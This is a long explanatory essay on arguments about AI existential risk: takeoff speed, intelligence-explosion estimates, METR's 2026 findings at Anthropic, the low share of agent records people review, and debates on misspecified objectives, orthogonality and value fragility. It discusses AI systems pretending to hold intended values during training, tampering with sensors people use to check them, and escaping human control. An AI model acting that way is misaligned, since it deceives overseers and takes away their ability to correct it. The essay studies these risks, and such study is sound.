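Yudkowsky replied that the important difference was "recursivity", or how quickly a competitor's output feeds into its next round of work. He thought this helped to explain why human brains took over the world and Engelbart did not. A computer mouse speeds up some of an engineer's tasks but doesn't improve the engineer's brain, whereas an AI system that designs a better AI system produces a better designer. Hanson was not persuaded that AI systems would have a greater cumulative advantage than human teams with good tools.

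If Hanson is right, many systems will have similar abilities, and people could use some of them to detect and contain the errors of others. This would protect against one faulty system, but the protection is weaker if developers train all their systems in similar ways and give them the same fault.

### Christiano's gradual takeoff

The AI researcher Paul Christiano also expects no sudden jump, but for a different reason. In *Takeoff Speeds* (2018), he argued that before anyone builds an AI system that can transform the world very quickly, someone will build a slightly worse one that transforms it more slowly. He expects competition to make developers use each improvement as soon as it is worth using.

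Christiano defines a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. At 3% annual growth, output takes about 23 years to double. Doubling in four years requires about 19% a year, so even his slow takeoff would involve much faster growth than the world economy has ever seen.

People who expect a fast takeoff often point to human evolution. Human brains are built much like chimpanzee brains, yet humans have become vastly more powerful. Christiano replied that evolution was not selecting the ancestors of chimpanzees for their ability to invent technology, so it could leave large gains in that ability unused. He argued that AI developers do look for economically useful abilities and are likely to find the intermediate steps.

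A slow takeoff would make errors easier to correct, since people would have years of experience with weaker systems and a commercial reason to fix their faults. But four years is a short time to pass laws or train inspectors, and Christiano did not conclude that a slow takeoff would be safe.

### Do new ideas become too hard to find?

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad criticises the claim that self-improving systems will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. He thinks such a striking claim needs strong evidence, and that Bostrom and others have not supplied it. He points out that good ideas tend to become harder to find, a single slow step can hold up a whole process, and computers face physical limits. In several fields, performance has improved only steadily while computing power has grown exponentially.

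His best-known evidence is economists' estimate that doubling the density of a computer chip takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. In Bostrom's terms, recalcitrance has risen. But chips continued to improve exponentially for decades because companies hired more researchers. If AI systems did the research, better technology would expand the workforce, so the outcome would depend on whether the workforce grew faster than the difficulty of the research.

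Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, try to answer this with data. Their 22 authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, two of the leading AI companies. They define an intelligence explosion as a dramatic acceleration, driven by AI, that compresses years of progress into months or less. They consider what would happen after AI systems had automated all AI research, with the amount of computing hardware held fixed:

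(1/A) dA/dt = cA^(λ − β)

Here A is the quality of AI software, λ measures how much extra research effort speeds up discovery, and β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. The left-hand side is the growth rate. If λ is greater than β, growth accelerates as the software improves.

Chan and colleagues use earlier estimates that average 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β. With these values, each doubling of software quality takes 76% as long as the previous one. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the first nine take about 17 months, and progress is then more than ten times as fast as at the start. Progress that takes a year at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

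The result is sensitive to the estimates. If λ were 0.90, each doubling would take 8% longer than the previous one, and nine would take 56 months. The data cannot rule this out, because in two of the three areas of AI research they cover, the 90% interval for λ/β includes values below 1. The estimates also come from years when developers were rapidly buying more hardware, so some of the gains attributed to research may have needed the extra computing power.

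Thorstad's point about slow steps applies here too, because a large training run can take three months or more, and by the third doubling in the 17-month calculation, software quality is doubling in about 2.6 months. Developers might avoid the delay by repeatedly improving a model they have already trained, but Chan and colleagues are unsure how far this could go, or whether experiments will need ever more computing power. They conclude that an intelligence explosion is possible, and that AI's contribution to research has not reached the necessary threshold but is probably approaching it.

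### How strong is the feedback so far?

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures the length of task that a system can complete half the time. It calls this the system's "time horizon" and defines a task's length as the time a human expert would need to do it. Chan and colleagues report that the time horizon doubled about every seven months at first and about every three months since 2024. But METR said in May 2026 that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, which the best models had already reached. A shorter doubling time is also not enough for an explosion. If it stays at three months, growth is still exponential, as in Bostrom's case of constant recalcitrance. Faster spending on hardware could also shorten the doubling time without AI systems contributing to the research.

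Anthropic estimated that its AI model Claude "led" less than 1% of the company's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August, though it noted that it used its own models to make these ratings. The share of work done by AI can also give a misleading impression of speed. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, the whole would take 74% as long, so research would be only about 1.35 times as fast. At 90%, it would be ten times as fast. Anthropic reported in September that it had found no sustained twofold acceleration.

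Cunningham and colleagues work out that progress in algorithms accelerates by itself if a 1% improvement raises the pace of further improvement by more than 1%. If the pace rises by exactly 1%, growth is exponential, and if it rises by less, growth slows down. These three cases correspond to falling, constant and rising recalcitrance.

Their condition is that the product of three quantities must be greater than 1. The first, the return to research effort, is about 1. The second, the effect of better algorithms on AI capability, is about 6.5. The third, the increase in research effort from each extra point of capability, must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 raised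 its research productivity by more than about 15%.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual figure is about 9%. While Anthropic's models gained 16 points, its staff came to report that AI made them four times as productive. The staff probably overestimated this gain, which would make the true figure even lower. But the 9% is an average over earlier models that were of little use for research and later ones that helped much more, and the return seems to be rising. Cunningham and colleagues therefore do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

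They also distinguish narrow from broad capabilities. AI systems may improve quickly at tasks with answers that a computer can check, such as making a program run faster, and more slowly at everything else. That might speed up AI research without giving the systems much more influence over the world. The acceleration could also end when the easy improvements run out.

There is some evidence for bottlenecks. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare AI agents to robots that pick the apples on the lowest branches. METR tested six AI models on a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. People had already made the training 33 times as fast in 82 steps. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, each AI model could spend up to $10,000, but the models added only small improvements. But two of the economists behind the feedback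 model wrote in a note for METR (2026) that the evidence for bottlenecks is not overwhelming, and that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### METR's investigation at Anthropic

Newer evidence points towards faster growth. METR spent about 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff, and published its findings on 5 November 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, but considered this number very uncertain.

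The difference from Anthropic's September finding may be partly due to which models METR could see. The blogger thezvi argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone fit a single jump followed by the old rate of progress, but that this explanation fails once the unreleased models are included. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR, using Anthropic's own index of test scores, estimated the rate at 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

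METR cautioned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement, and that progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. In informal polls, staff who used the newest internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated this as very weak evidence. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but it was not confident and had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders cannot properly check the conclusions.

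People still direct the research at Anthropic and use AI mostly as an assistant, so this is not yet the process Good described. A single doubling of speed also differs from growth that keeps accelerating. But the doubling already leaves less time to correct an error before systems become more capable, because a repair that takes six months now spans as much progress as a year did before.

Forecasters have changed their minds too. In December 2025, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) moved the expected date for fully automated coding about three to five years later, partly because of a lower estimate of how much AI would help before then. The project's November 2026 update is titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". Such a large reversal in 11 months is a reason not to rely heavily on either forecast.

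### How quickly can people find errors?

Most of these measurements concern how fast capability grows. There is less evidence about how fast errors are corrected, but some of it is worrying. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) uses Anthropic's figures to estimate how much of the work of Anthropic's AI agents is reviewed by people. Automated monitors flag about 100,000 records a week, or one or two in every thousand, and people examine about 50 of those, so they see at most about one record in a million.

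AI monitors still check the work that people don't review, and they examine far more than any human team could. But they might share the fault they are supposed to detect. People also have a commercial reason to check less. Anthropic found that Claude sessions spent about 80% of their time waiting for human input. As AI does more of the remaining work, human review becomes the main cause of delay, so removing it speeds up the work more.

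Pistillo and colleagues also worry that a faulty system could pass its errors on when it helps to train its successor. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that AI systems able to build their own successors might increase the risk of people losing control. Suppose each generation's scores differ from those of the previous one by at most 0.01. After nine generations, they could differ from people's scores by 0.09, and the system could leave people 0.18 worse off than the best outcome, even though each generation would look almost identical to the one before it. This is the worst case, because some errors might cancel out and people could compare each new system with the original standard instead of only with its predecessor.

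AI can also speed up correction. Chan and colleagues note that in mainly digital areas such as computer security, attacks and defences might advance at the same pace. Elsewhere, defences often depend on slower physical work. AI could help design both a virus and a vaccine, but the virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture the vaccine and give it to each patient.

People could also slow the growth. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the industry in September 2026 to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. METR's investigation at Anthropic, under way at the time, found that development was accelerating.

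### Errors in a gradual takeoff

The claim that people have only one chance is much less convincing if growth is gradual, because they can study many imperfect systems, repair them and use what they learn in the next ones. But Christiano argued in *What Failure Looks Like* (2019) that small errors could lead to a catastrophe even without an intelligence explosion.

He argues that AI makes it easier to achieve goals that people can measure than goals they cannot. A system can learn to persuade people more easily than to help them find out what is true, and it can reduce reported crimes without preventing crime. At first the benefits are real, and people correct the most obvious failures by choosing better measures. But as AI systems take over more of the work, people find it harder to understand what is happening and rely more on those measures. Eventually they may no longer be able to steer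 society towards what they care about. That would be a permanent loss of control, and perhaps of most of the future's value, even if nobody died.

Suppose AI systems bring three units of measurable benefit every year. They also cause an unmeasured loss of one unit in the first year, two in the second, three in the third and so on. People are better off overall for the first four years, back where they started after five, and worse off from the sixth. The official figures show a gain of three units every year.

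This version of the argument holds even if recalcitrance doesn't fall, but only if people miss the losses for a long time or find them too hard to reverse. That is far from certain, because societies have often noticed and reduced slow harms that official measures left out, such as air pollution. Christiano expects less success with AI because the same systems would increasingly produce the reports, explanations and advice that people use to decide whether anything is wrong.

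## Would a highly intelligent system misunderstand what people want?

The argument describes a system that becomes too powerful for people to correct but still pursues something nobody wanted. Many people find this combination absurd. To take over the world, a system would have to predict how engineers, generals and voters would react to its plans. A system that understood people well enough to do that would certainly know that the owners of a paperclip factory did not want the Earth turned into paperclips. On this view, a system is either too stupid to be dangerous or clever enough to see the mistake in its instructions. If this is right, errors in an objective should shrink as capability grows.

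The computer scientist Bill Hibbard made this objection to Yudkowsky in 2006. Yudkowsky had imagined a neural network that learns to tell smiling faces from frowning ones. A superintelligence that used the network's output as its objective might fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces, because the network would classify them as smiles. Hibbard replied that this system was supposed to be intelligent enough to control the galaxy but unable to tell a tiny smiley face from a human face.

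### Loosemore's nanny

Loosemore (2014) took the objection further in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, arguing that the scenario is logically incoherent. His nanny is a machine instructed to maximise human pleasure, and it decides to put everyone on a drip of dopamine, a brain chemical linked to pleasure. Loosemore imagines the programmers telling it that its reasoning can go wrong and that the drip plan is a perfect example, and the story works only if the machine replies that it doesn't care.

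Loosemore argues that no coherent system could reply this way. It would know that its concepts have vague boundaries, that its probabilities contain errors and that it often has to stop a search early. But the story requires it to treat its conclusions as beyond question, an assumption he calls the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility".

He traces this assumption to a picture of AI as a logic engine with explicit goal statements, and points out that nobody has built a general intelligence that way. He prefers a design in which a system chooses by satisfying many weak constraints at once, so one badly worded goal cannot override everything else. He cites the world's seven billion human minds as working examples of this design. He even expects a badly designed logic engine to notice the contradiction and redesign itself to be safe, though in *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*,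 the version he posted on the forum LessWrong, he expects it to become only "(probably) safer".

A commenter on Loosemore's essay answered that the nanny and the smiley faces were illustrations, and that developers could probably guard against any particular failure but could not list every one in advance. The reply is fair about the examples, but it doesn't answer the charge of incoherence.

### Knowing what people meant and acting on it

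Bostrom answered that charge in *Superintelligence*. A system that plans to put electrodes in people's brains may understand that its programmers meant something else. But its final goal is to make people happy as its code defines happiness, not to do what the programmers meant, so it would care about their intentions only as a means to its own goal. Rob Bensinger, who works at Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, made the same point in the title of a 2013 essay, *The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care*.

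Suppose a system is choosing between two plans. Freezing people's faces would produce 100 smiles and make nobody happy. Improving people's lives would make 60 people happy, and all 60 would smile. The system is 99.9% sure that its programmers wanted happiness and chose smiles only as a sign of it. If its objective is to produce smiles, the first plan scores 100 and the second scores 60, and knowing what the programmers wanted doesn't change either score. If its objective is to produce whatever the programmers meant, the first plan has an expected score of only 0.1 (a 0.1% chance of scoring 100), and the second still scores 60.

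So the nanny's reply is callous but not illogical. Because its reasoning is fallible, it should check whether the drip will produce as much pleasure as it expects. But the programmers' protest is evidence of what they meant, not of how much pleasure the drip will produce, and what they meant matters to the nanny only if its objective refers to it. Similarly, MIRI's 2017 research agenda notes that people who learn that sexual pleasure evolved because it led to reproduction don't conclude that contraception is wrong.

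Loosemore's argument is stronger when applied to a system that has to interpret its objective. If a machine takes the words "make people happy" as evidence of what someone wants, that person's protest is a good reason to think it has misread them.

In *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (2011), Yudkowsky considered an obvious safeguard, code that compares the system's objective with what the programmers say they intended. He thought this an extremely good idea but not a complete solution, because a system that maximised the programmers' satisfaction with its code might rewire their brains if that were the easiest way to do it. Loosemore replied that a system ordered to consult the programmers before acting would have to ask them before it rewired anyone. He is right if consulting them is a strict rule, but Yudkowsky's example was a system that maximises a quantity. Their disagreement therefore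 depends on whether developers can build a system that will not break the rule to get better results.

As another remedy, Bensinger considered telling an early, weak system to adopt the right values once it was clever enough to understand them. He objected that programmers would have to write this instruction in code before the system could understand what they meant. If they wrote it wrongly, the system's later understanding would not correct the mistake.

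### Two notions of intelligence

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021), the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argued that an intelligent system might correct its goals as well as its beliefs. They reduced the case for AI risk to two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, which is roughly Bostrom's orthogonality thesis.

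"Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality: Can We Have It Both Ways?" (Müller and Cannon, 2021) argues that "intelligence" has a different meaning in each of the argument's two premises. The first premise, that AI may become superintelligent and escape human control, is about general intelligence. This covers everything people can do with their minds, including thinking about which goals are worth having. The second premise, that any level of intelligence can be combined with any goal, is about instrumental intelligence, or skill at achieving whatever goals one already has. A system with general intelligence that was given the goal of making paperclips might think about that goal and give it up.

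Müller and Cannon give the example of a superintelligent machine whose goal is to win at the board game Go. People who worry about AI risk readily suppose it will realise that it cannot win if someone turns it off, or that killing everyone would improve its chances. Müller and Cannon ask why it would never also realise that killing everyone is bad, other things being equal.

*AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (Häggström, 2021) replies that the machine can consider the thought that killing everyone is bad without accepting it. Intelligence makes false claims harder to believe, so a superintelligence would not conclude that the moon is made of green cheese. If "bad" means "leads to fewer wins at Go", killing everyone is not bad if the number of wins stays the same. If "bad" means "causes suffering" or "breaks the Ten Commandments", the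 machine can agree that killing everyone is bad and do it anyway, because its only goal is to win at Go.

Häggström says the same about reflection on goals. A paperclip maximiser that considers whether to protect ecosystems instead needs a standard for comparing the two goals. Its only standard is the number of paperclips, so it will nearly always keep the goal it has. He allows for exceptions, such as when a more powerful machine threatens to smash the maximiser unless it switches to protecting ecosystems, and offers a permanent heap of 10^17 paperclips if it agrees. The maximiser would agree, but only to get more paperclips. Häggström concludes that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises.

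Häggström also points out a weakness in his own defence. It assumes that a system can have a final goal that no discovery would change, which is part of what is in dispute. There might be objective moral truths that any sufficiently intelligent agent would discover and that anyone who knew them would act on. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order", since philosophers disagree about every part of it. If it is true, the machine would probably give up its goal of making paperclips.

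Even then, people might not be safe. If pleasure is the only thing that matters morally, a superintelligence might convert human bodies into matter that produces more pleasure per kilogram. Häggström is sceptical of the Tall Order but does not claim to have refuted it. Someone who gives it a 20% chance, and who thinks moral truth would protect people, should reduce their estimate of the risk by a fifth. Häggström puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI in the next 100 years at around 10%.

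The AI researcher Stuart Armstrong suggested an intermediate possibility to him, that reflection might lead systems to one of several stable goals, depending on where they started. A small error in the initial objective would then be harmless if reflection still led to a good goal, but could be disastrous if it led to a bad one. Neither of them claims to know that goals behave this way.

### Petersen's case for an ethical superintelligence

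In *Superintelligence as superethical* (2016), the philosopher Steve Petersen starts from the same gaps in objectives that worry Bostrom. He notes that even "maximise paperclips" doesn't specify whether staples count, or whether a paperclip still counts if it is 20 nanometres long or has no paper left to hold. If only useful paperclips count, the maximiser becomes much less threatening. Programmers could not settle every such question in advance, so a system with a complex goal would have to learn what its goal is.

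This creates a puzzle that Petersen calls "Hume's dilemma". To learn a final goal, a system needs some standard of success, but that standard seems to be its real final goal. Petersen answers that the standard can be coherence, meaning how well the system's beliefs, plans and possible goals fit together. He compares this to Scrooge, who comes to value warmth over money. We think Scrooge has changed what he fundamentally values and is better for it.

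Petersen argues that coherence would lead such a system towards ethics. It has to plan together with its future selves. For software that can copy and divide itself, there is no sharp line between a future self and a descendant, so the system will see itself as one part of a chain of agents with connected goals. Its designers come earlier in the same chain, so to work out its own goal, it should ask why they wanted paperclips. Their goals are in turn connected with other people's, and Petersen thinks that making everyone's goals cohere is close to what ethical reasoning is.

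The weakest step in Petersen's argument is the one from a system's successors to its designers. A system has a reason to make its successors share its goal, because they will affect whether it achieves that goal, but it has no such reason to adopt its designers' goals. A woman can know exactly what career her parents hoped she would have and choose a different one without being incoherent. Petersen also mentions the philosopher Allan Gibbard's example of a perfectly coherent Caligula who seeks as much suffering as possible. Petersen thinks a superintelligence's beliefs about personal identity would steer it away from such a goal, but this depends on the same step.

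Petersen says that each of his claims is plausible but that all of them together are much less so, and he gives about a 30% chance that superintelligences would automatically be ethical. Six steps with an 82% chance each would give about this figure. His argument doesn't cover goals simple enough to program completely, such as making as many objects as possible from a particular alloy in an exact shape and size. He accepts that people would be in serious trouble if a system with a goal like that could become superintelligent.

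### What language models changed

For most of this debate, no machine could reliably understand an ordinary request. Language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text, changed this. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Barnett (2023) argued that OpenAI's model GPT-4 was evidence against part of the older case, because it gave mostly reasonable answers to ethical questions and generally did what users intended even when their words could be read another way.

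Barnett's argument was about value identification, MIRI's term for the problem of finding an explicit function that rates outcomes as people would. He accepted that MIRI's researchers had always expected a superintelligence to understand human values, and he did not claim that GPT-4 cared about them. A system that merely understands human values doesn't provide such a function, because it might lie or stay silent. But developers can describe an outcome to a language model, ask how good it is and use the answer as a score. Barnett expected these answers to become about as reliable as an average person's judgement. He argued that MIRI had presented value identification as hard and should now consider aligning AI with human values easier than it had expected.

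Yudkowsky replied that the hard part was always shaping what a system prefers, not getting it to understand people, a point he made again later in his note on the outcome pump. He compared better prediction to better ball bearings in a perpetual motion machine. They would be useful if the machine could work, but they don't solve its main problem.

Nate Soares, another MIRI researcher, doubted that ordinary moral judgement was the relevant skill. Knowing when to call an ambulance is much easier than naming something that would still be good after a superintelligence had optimised it as hard as it could. He thought people could not do this directly, though careful people might do it indirectly by telling the system to work out what they would want after long reflection. A system that relied on a language model's picture of human reflection might do much worse, because subtle flaws in that picture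 could lead to large differences in the outcome.

The 2ε bound holds only if the scores are nearly right for every possible plan. This supports part of Soares's reply, because a model that judges ordinary cases well may still badly misjudge a few unusual ones. Barnett anticipated a demand for better than human-level judgement and called it unreasonable. He pointed out that Yudkowsky's burning-building essay was about capturing the judgements "you would make", rather than those of an ideal moral reasoner.

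Bensinger questioned how much the new ability would help. A commenter on Barnett's post suggested that a programmer could now specify human values in a few words, by telling the machine to ask GPT what is good. Bensinger replied that it takes just as few words to tell the machine to dial a random phone number and ask whoever picks up. A critic objected that a stranger would be slower than the machine and would lack context, whereas a language model could be part of the machine and share its information. That is an advantage, but developers would still need a way to make the machine act on the answer.

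Bensinger also gave a reason why a system that understands the world well might not have good values. He argued that training corrects false beliefs because they lead to bad predictions, but a system that has the wrong goal can predict just as well as one that has the right goal. One critic replied that developers decide what training penalises, so they can penalise bad behaviour as well as bad predictions. Bensinger answered that a system might behave well only because this served some other goal, and training would then have nothing to correct.

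Another commenter, who mostly agreed with MIRI, accepted that current language models care about people's preferences. He argued that the difficulty is getting powerful systems to care robustly, so that they have no competing goals, apply the right values in new situations and keep to them under much stronger optimisation.

### What the older texts claimed

Each side says the other has misread MIRI's early work. The texts from 2007 to 2014 partly support both.

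| Text | Where the error lies | Would better understanding fix it? |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's outcome pump (2007) | The wish leaves out most of what the user wants | The pump has no mind, so the question doesn't arise |
| Yudkowsky's smile detector (2008) | A concept learned from examples includes the wrong things | No, if the detector's output remains the objective |
| Yudkowsky on checking code (2011) | The code differs from what the programmers intended | Only if the system has a correct instruction to act on it |
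| Bensinger's genie (2013) | Programmers write the objective before they understand their own values | No |
| Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) | The code's definition of happiness is wrong | No |

None of the arguments in these texts depends on a superintelligence misunderstanding people, so the popular claim that language models have refuted them on this point is mistaken. This also answers Hibbard. A superintelligence could tell a smiley face from a human face and still make smiley faces, because both satisfy its objective.

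Barnett is right that these writers thought an objective would be very hard to state. Petersen quotes Bostrom's view that writing out a complete human goal in code was "hopelessly out of reach", partly because programming languages have no basic term for happiness. Bostrom instead proposed systems that would learn their values. In a 2017 talk, Soares still used the Mickey Mouse film version of the sorcerer's apprentice to illustrate a badly stated objective. He called it a "pretty realistic" fictional picture of AI.

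MIRI's defenders are also right that the early texts are about what a system pursues. In most of them, the system pursues whatever objective its programmers write down, so a mistake in the code makes it pursue the wrong thing. The texts did not need to say whether specifying what people want was harder than making a system pursue it, because solving one problem would largely have solved the other. With language models the two problems are separate, since a model can correctly explain a wish that a developer states in plain English without necessarily acting on it.

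The early writers also expected language understanding to arrive much later. In 2010, Yudkowsky replied "Well said" to someone who thought controlling the Earth's destiny would be only modestly harder than understanding an English sentence. Bensinger has acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky did not expect AI systems so early to use language as well as GPT-3 or GPT-4 do. If a system could understand plain English only when it was already nearly powerful enough to take over, developers would have little time to use that ability to improve its objective.

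A year after his post, Barnett regretted his careless wording but kept his main conclusion. He wrote that around 2015 many people on LessWrong expected a general AI system to follow a slightly flawed goal to its logical extreme, and that current language models usually don't treat instructions this way. This is good evidence that today's systems don't behave like a literal-minded genie, but weaker evidence about systems that search much harder for ways to achieve a goal.

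### Stating, understanding and pursuing an objective

Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to manage its waiting list. If the managers tell it to make the list shorter, it might remove patients without treating them, because the managers have stated the wrong objective. If they ask it to put the most urgent patients first, it might misunderstand "urgent" to mean "waiting longest". Or it might be able to explain exactly what the managers want and still remove untreated patients, because its training rewarded shorter lists and it learned to pursue them.

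The original argument about misspecified objectives was mainly about the difficulty of specifying the right objective. It assumed that a superintelligence could understand what people want, and usually that it would pursue whatever objective its programmers gave it. Language models have made it much easier to state an ordinary request, but developers still have to specify an objective when they choose what to reward during training. Marklund and colleagues showed that a reward can look sensible and still be wrong.

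Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, centres on the third problem. They argue that current methods would give a powerful AI system a messy mix of strange drives that happened to produce well-rewarded behaviour in training. On this view, the system's real objective might be one that nobody wrote down, so correcting the wording of its instructions would not help.

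*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* accepts that strange motives, and potentially even minor flaws, would be a problem in a system that optimised long-term goals extremely hard. But it argues that developers can instead aim for a system that follows instructions safely, which should tolerate much larger errors in its other motives. Training would still have to make the system care about following instructions safely, so the dispute is now about how accurately training can instil values and how much accuracy is enough.

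## Are the values that AI systems learn close enough to human values?

Training will probably never give an AI system exactly the values its developers want. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, argues that an exact match may not be necessary. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's potential.) If people can safely tolerate some distance between human values and the values a system learns, then showing that this distance is never zero doesn't show that the future will go badly. We also need to know how large the distance can safely be and how large it will be after training.

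### Human values as a region

People have somewhat different values, and Grace thinks they arguably still would after reflecting for as long as they liked. Human values therefore cover a region rather than a single point. If an AI system's values fell inside this region, you could expect the future it brought about to be no worse for you, on average, than one that other people chose. Your own values may also cover a region. You might reach one view of duty if you began by reading Kant and another if you began with Bentham, and a slightly misaligned system could have the same values as one of these versions of you.

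Grace also describes a wider region, which includes values unlike ours whose harmful effects can be prevented by incentives. For example, most cruel people do nothing too terrible because it isn't in their interests. She thinks this region is probably smaller for more capable systems, and she allows that in some directions the tolerable distance from human values might be zero.

Grace's argument compares an AI system with other people, which is of limited reassurance because dictators have human values too. In her 2019 essay, she pointed out that many companies, politicians and individuals already have aims that conflict with broad human values, and that laws and social pressure restrain them. A commenter replied that these restraints work largely because those people and companies have similar or fairly limited power. An AI system with ordinary human values and no rivals would escape these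 restraints.

### Faces without noses

Yudkowsky's main examples of fragility, such as the future without boredom, remove one value completely. Grace replies that such examples imply little about smaller changes. She compares values to faces. A face without a nose looks badly wrong, so faces could be called "fragile" in Yudkowsky's sense, but programs that learn to generate faces from photographs almost never leave out the nose. She showed eight faces from a website that generates portraits of people who don't exist, without picking the best ones. All eight looked normal, though she admitted to once seeing a face made of neon green goo.

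A person who lists human values from memory might forget boredom, much as a child who draws a face from memory might forget the nose. Grace suspects that writing such a list seemed closer to the plan for AI in 2009, when Yudkowsky published *Value is Fragile*, and that people kept his conclusion after machine learning changed how AI systems get their values.

Grace gives two further reasons to expect a small d. If people also learn many of their values from examples, the differences between people's values arise in a similar way to a trained system's errors and may be about as large. Developers can also reduce d by using more data. Grace says she cannot describe a difference that is small enough to survive a lot of training and still disastrous. She doubts that a slightly different concept of justice, or a little too much weight on satisfaction compared with joy, would ruin the future.

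Grace makes a large exception for systems that only pretend to have the intended values during training, as in Bostrom's treacherous turn. The real values of such a system could be almost anything. She thinks d is plausibly very small if developers avoid creating these systems, but she doesn't argue that they will.

### Typical faces and extreme faces

Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, object that a face generator only has to produce faces like those in its training data. People will also want AI systems to do things nobody has ever done, such as preventing all diseases, so there are no examples of success to copy. The obvious way to get such results is to search for plans that score higher than any in the training data.

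The equivalent for faces is to search for the image that scores highest on a program that measures how much an image looks like a face. Jenner and Treutlein say the result is not a face. Researchers who adjust an image to make part of a neural network respond as strongly as possible often get noise and fine repeating patterns instead of a recognisable object.

A random sample of generated faces might never include such an image, but a search for the highest-scoring image would find it. In the same way, a search would find the one overrated outcome in a million that random tests miss.

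Grace's analogy therefore works best for systems that imitate people. A system that did what a typical decent person would do might be as reliable as the face generator. Grace also gives an economic reason to expect systems that optimise less strongly. If a powerful optimiser tends to ruin anything its objective specifies slightly wrongly, it will also cause smaller problems for its users, who will prefer systems that do familiar things in familiar ways.

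Jenner and Treutlein accept that this could work for a task like driving a car. But a system that reliably succeeds at something all of humanity has failed at must find methods people haven't found. Jenner and Treutlein expect many of these methods to include steps such as gathering resources or manipulating people. Competition also makes tasks harder. An AI system that places political advertisements may be enough to win an election until the other party uses one too.

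They also disagree with Grace about which errors will remain after training. They accept the 2ε bound for objectives that are nearly right everywhere, but they expect training to leave large errors in a few situations. In their main example, an AI system tampers with the sensors that people use to check on it, so that people who judged the result from the sensors would approve of it even though something was wrong.

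More data of the same kind would not correct this error. If people give the same rating to a good outcome and a convincing fake, a system could learn to predict their ratings perfectly without learning to favor the good outcome. Its distance from their ratings would be zero, but it would still be far from what they want. Grace's claim that d shrinks with more data is therefore reliable only when the people who supply the data can tell good outcomes from fakes.

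### Which distance matters?

Grace's 2019 essay led to a long discussion in which people who seemed to disagree were often answering different questions. The AI researcher John Wentworth argued that "close" has no fixed meaning, because two objectives can be close in human terms but far apart in a neural network's representation, or the reverse. He therefore asked under which measure of distance human values are fragile.

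Suppose developers are choosing between two objectives for an AI system that plans evenings at a care home. The "cautious" objective gives safety 5% too much weight and is otherwise correct. The "camera" objective scores how happy the residents look on camera instead of how happy they are. The developers check each objective against the staff's choices on 1,000 past evenings. The cautious objective scores another plan above the staff's choice on 40 evenings, all of them close decisions, while the camera objective does so on only one, when a camera had frozen.

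The camera objective is 40 times closer to the staff's values if the developers count disagreements. But the cautious objective is much closer if they compare the worst mistake each could make, because the camera objective would give its highest score to a recording of smiling residents while the real residents went without supper. Whether this example shows that a tiny error can be disastrous therefore depends on the measure, since the same error is enormous when judged by the worst possible mistake.

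Alex Turner, another AI researcher, complained that the discussion left out what happens after the error. He defines fragility as a kind of sensitivity. We start with a situation and the dynamics, meaning the rules by which it develops, and ask how much a particular change affects the value of the result. In the care home, we keep the camera objective and change the dynamics:

- If the system can only choose between bingo, music and a film, the evenings go almost as well as before.
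- If it controls the video feed and searches for the plan with the highest score, it shows the recording.
- If it controls the feed but picks at random from the better plans that staff have used in the past, it almost never shows the recording.
- If it shows the recording but a nurse visits every room each hour, the residents get a late supper.

Turner thinks this explains why people talk past each other. Someone who expects a powerful optimiser to take over suddenly will say that value is fragile, while someone who expects many fairly well-behaved systems to keep each other in check will disagree. Yet they might agree completely about what each kind of system would do with the camera objective.

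Wentworth replied that the choice of distance measure can take the dynamics into account. For the system that controls the feed and searches for the top score, the relevant distance is the size of the worst mistake about any plan it could carry out. For the one that chooses the evening's entertainment, only mistakes about bingo, music and films count. The two approaches then give the same answers. Wentworth preferred his because researchers could study fragility once and apply the results to many scenarios.

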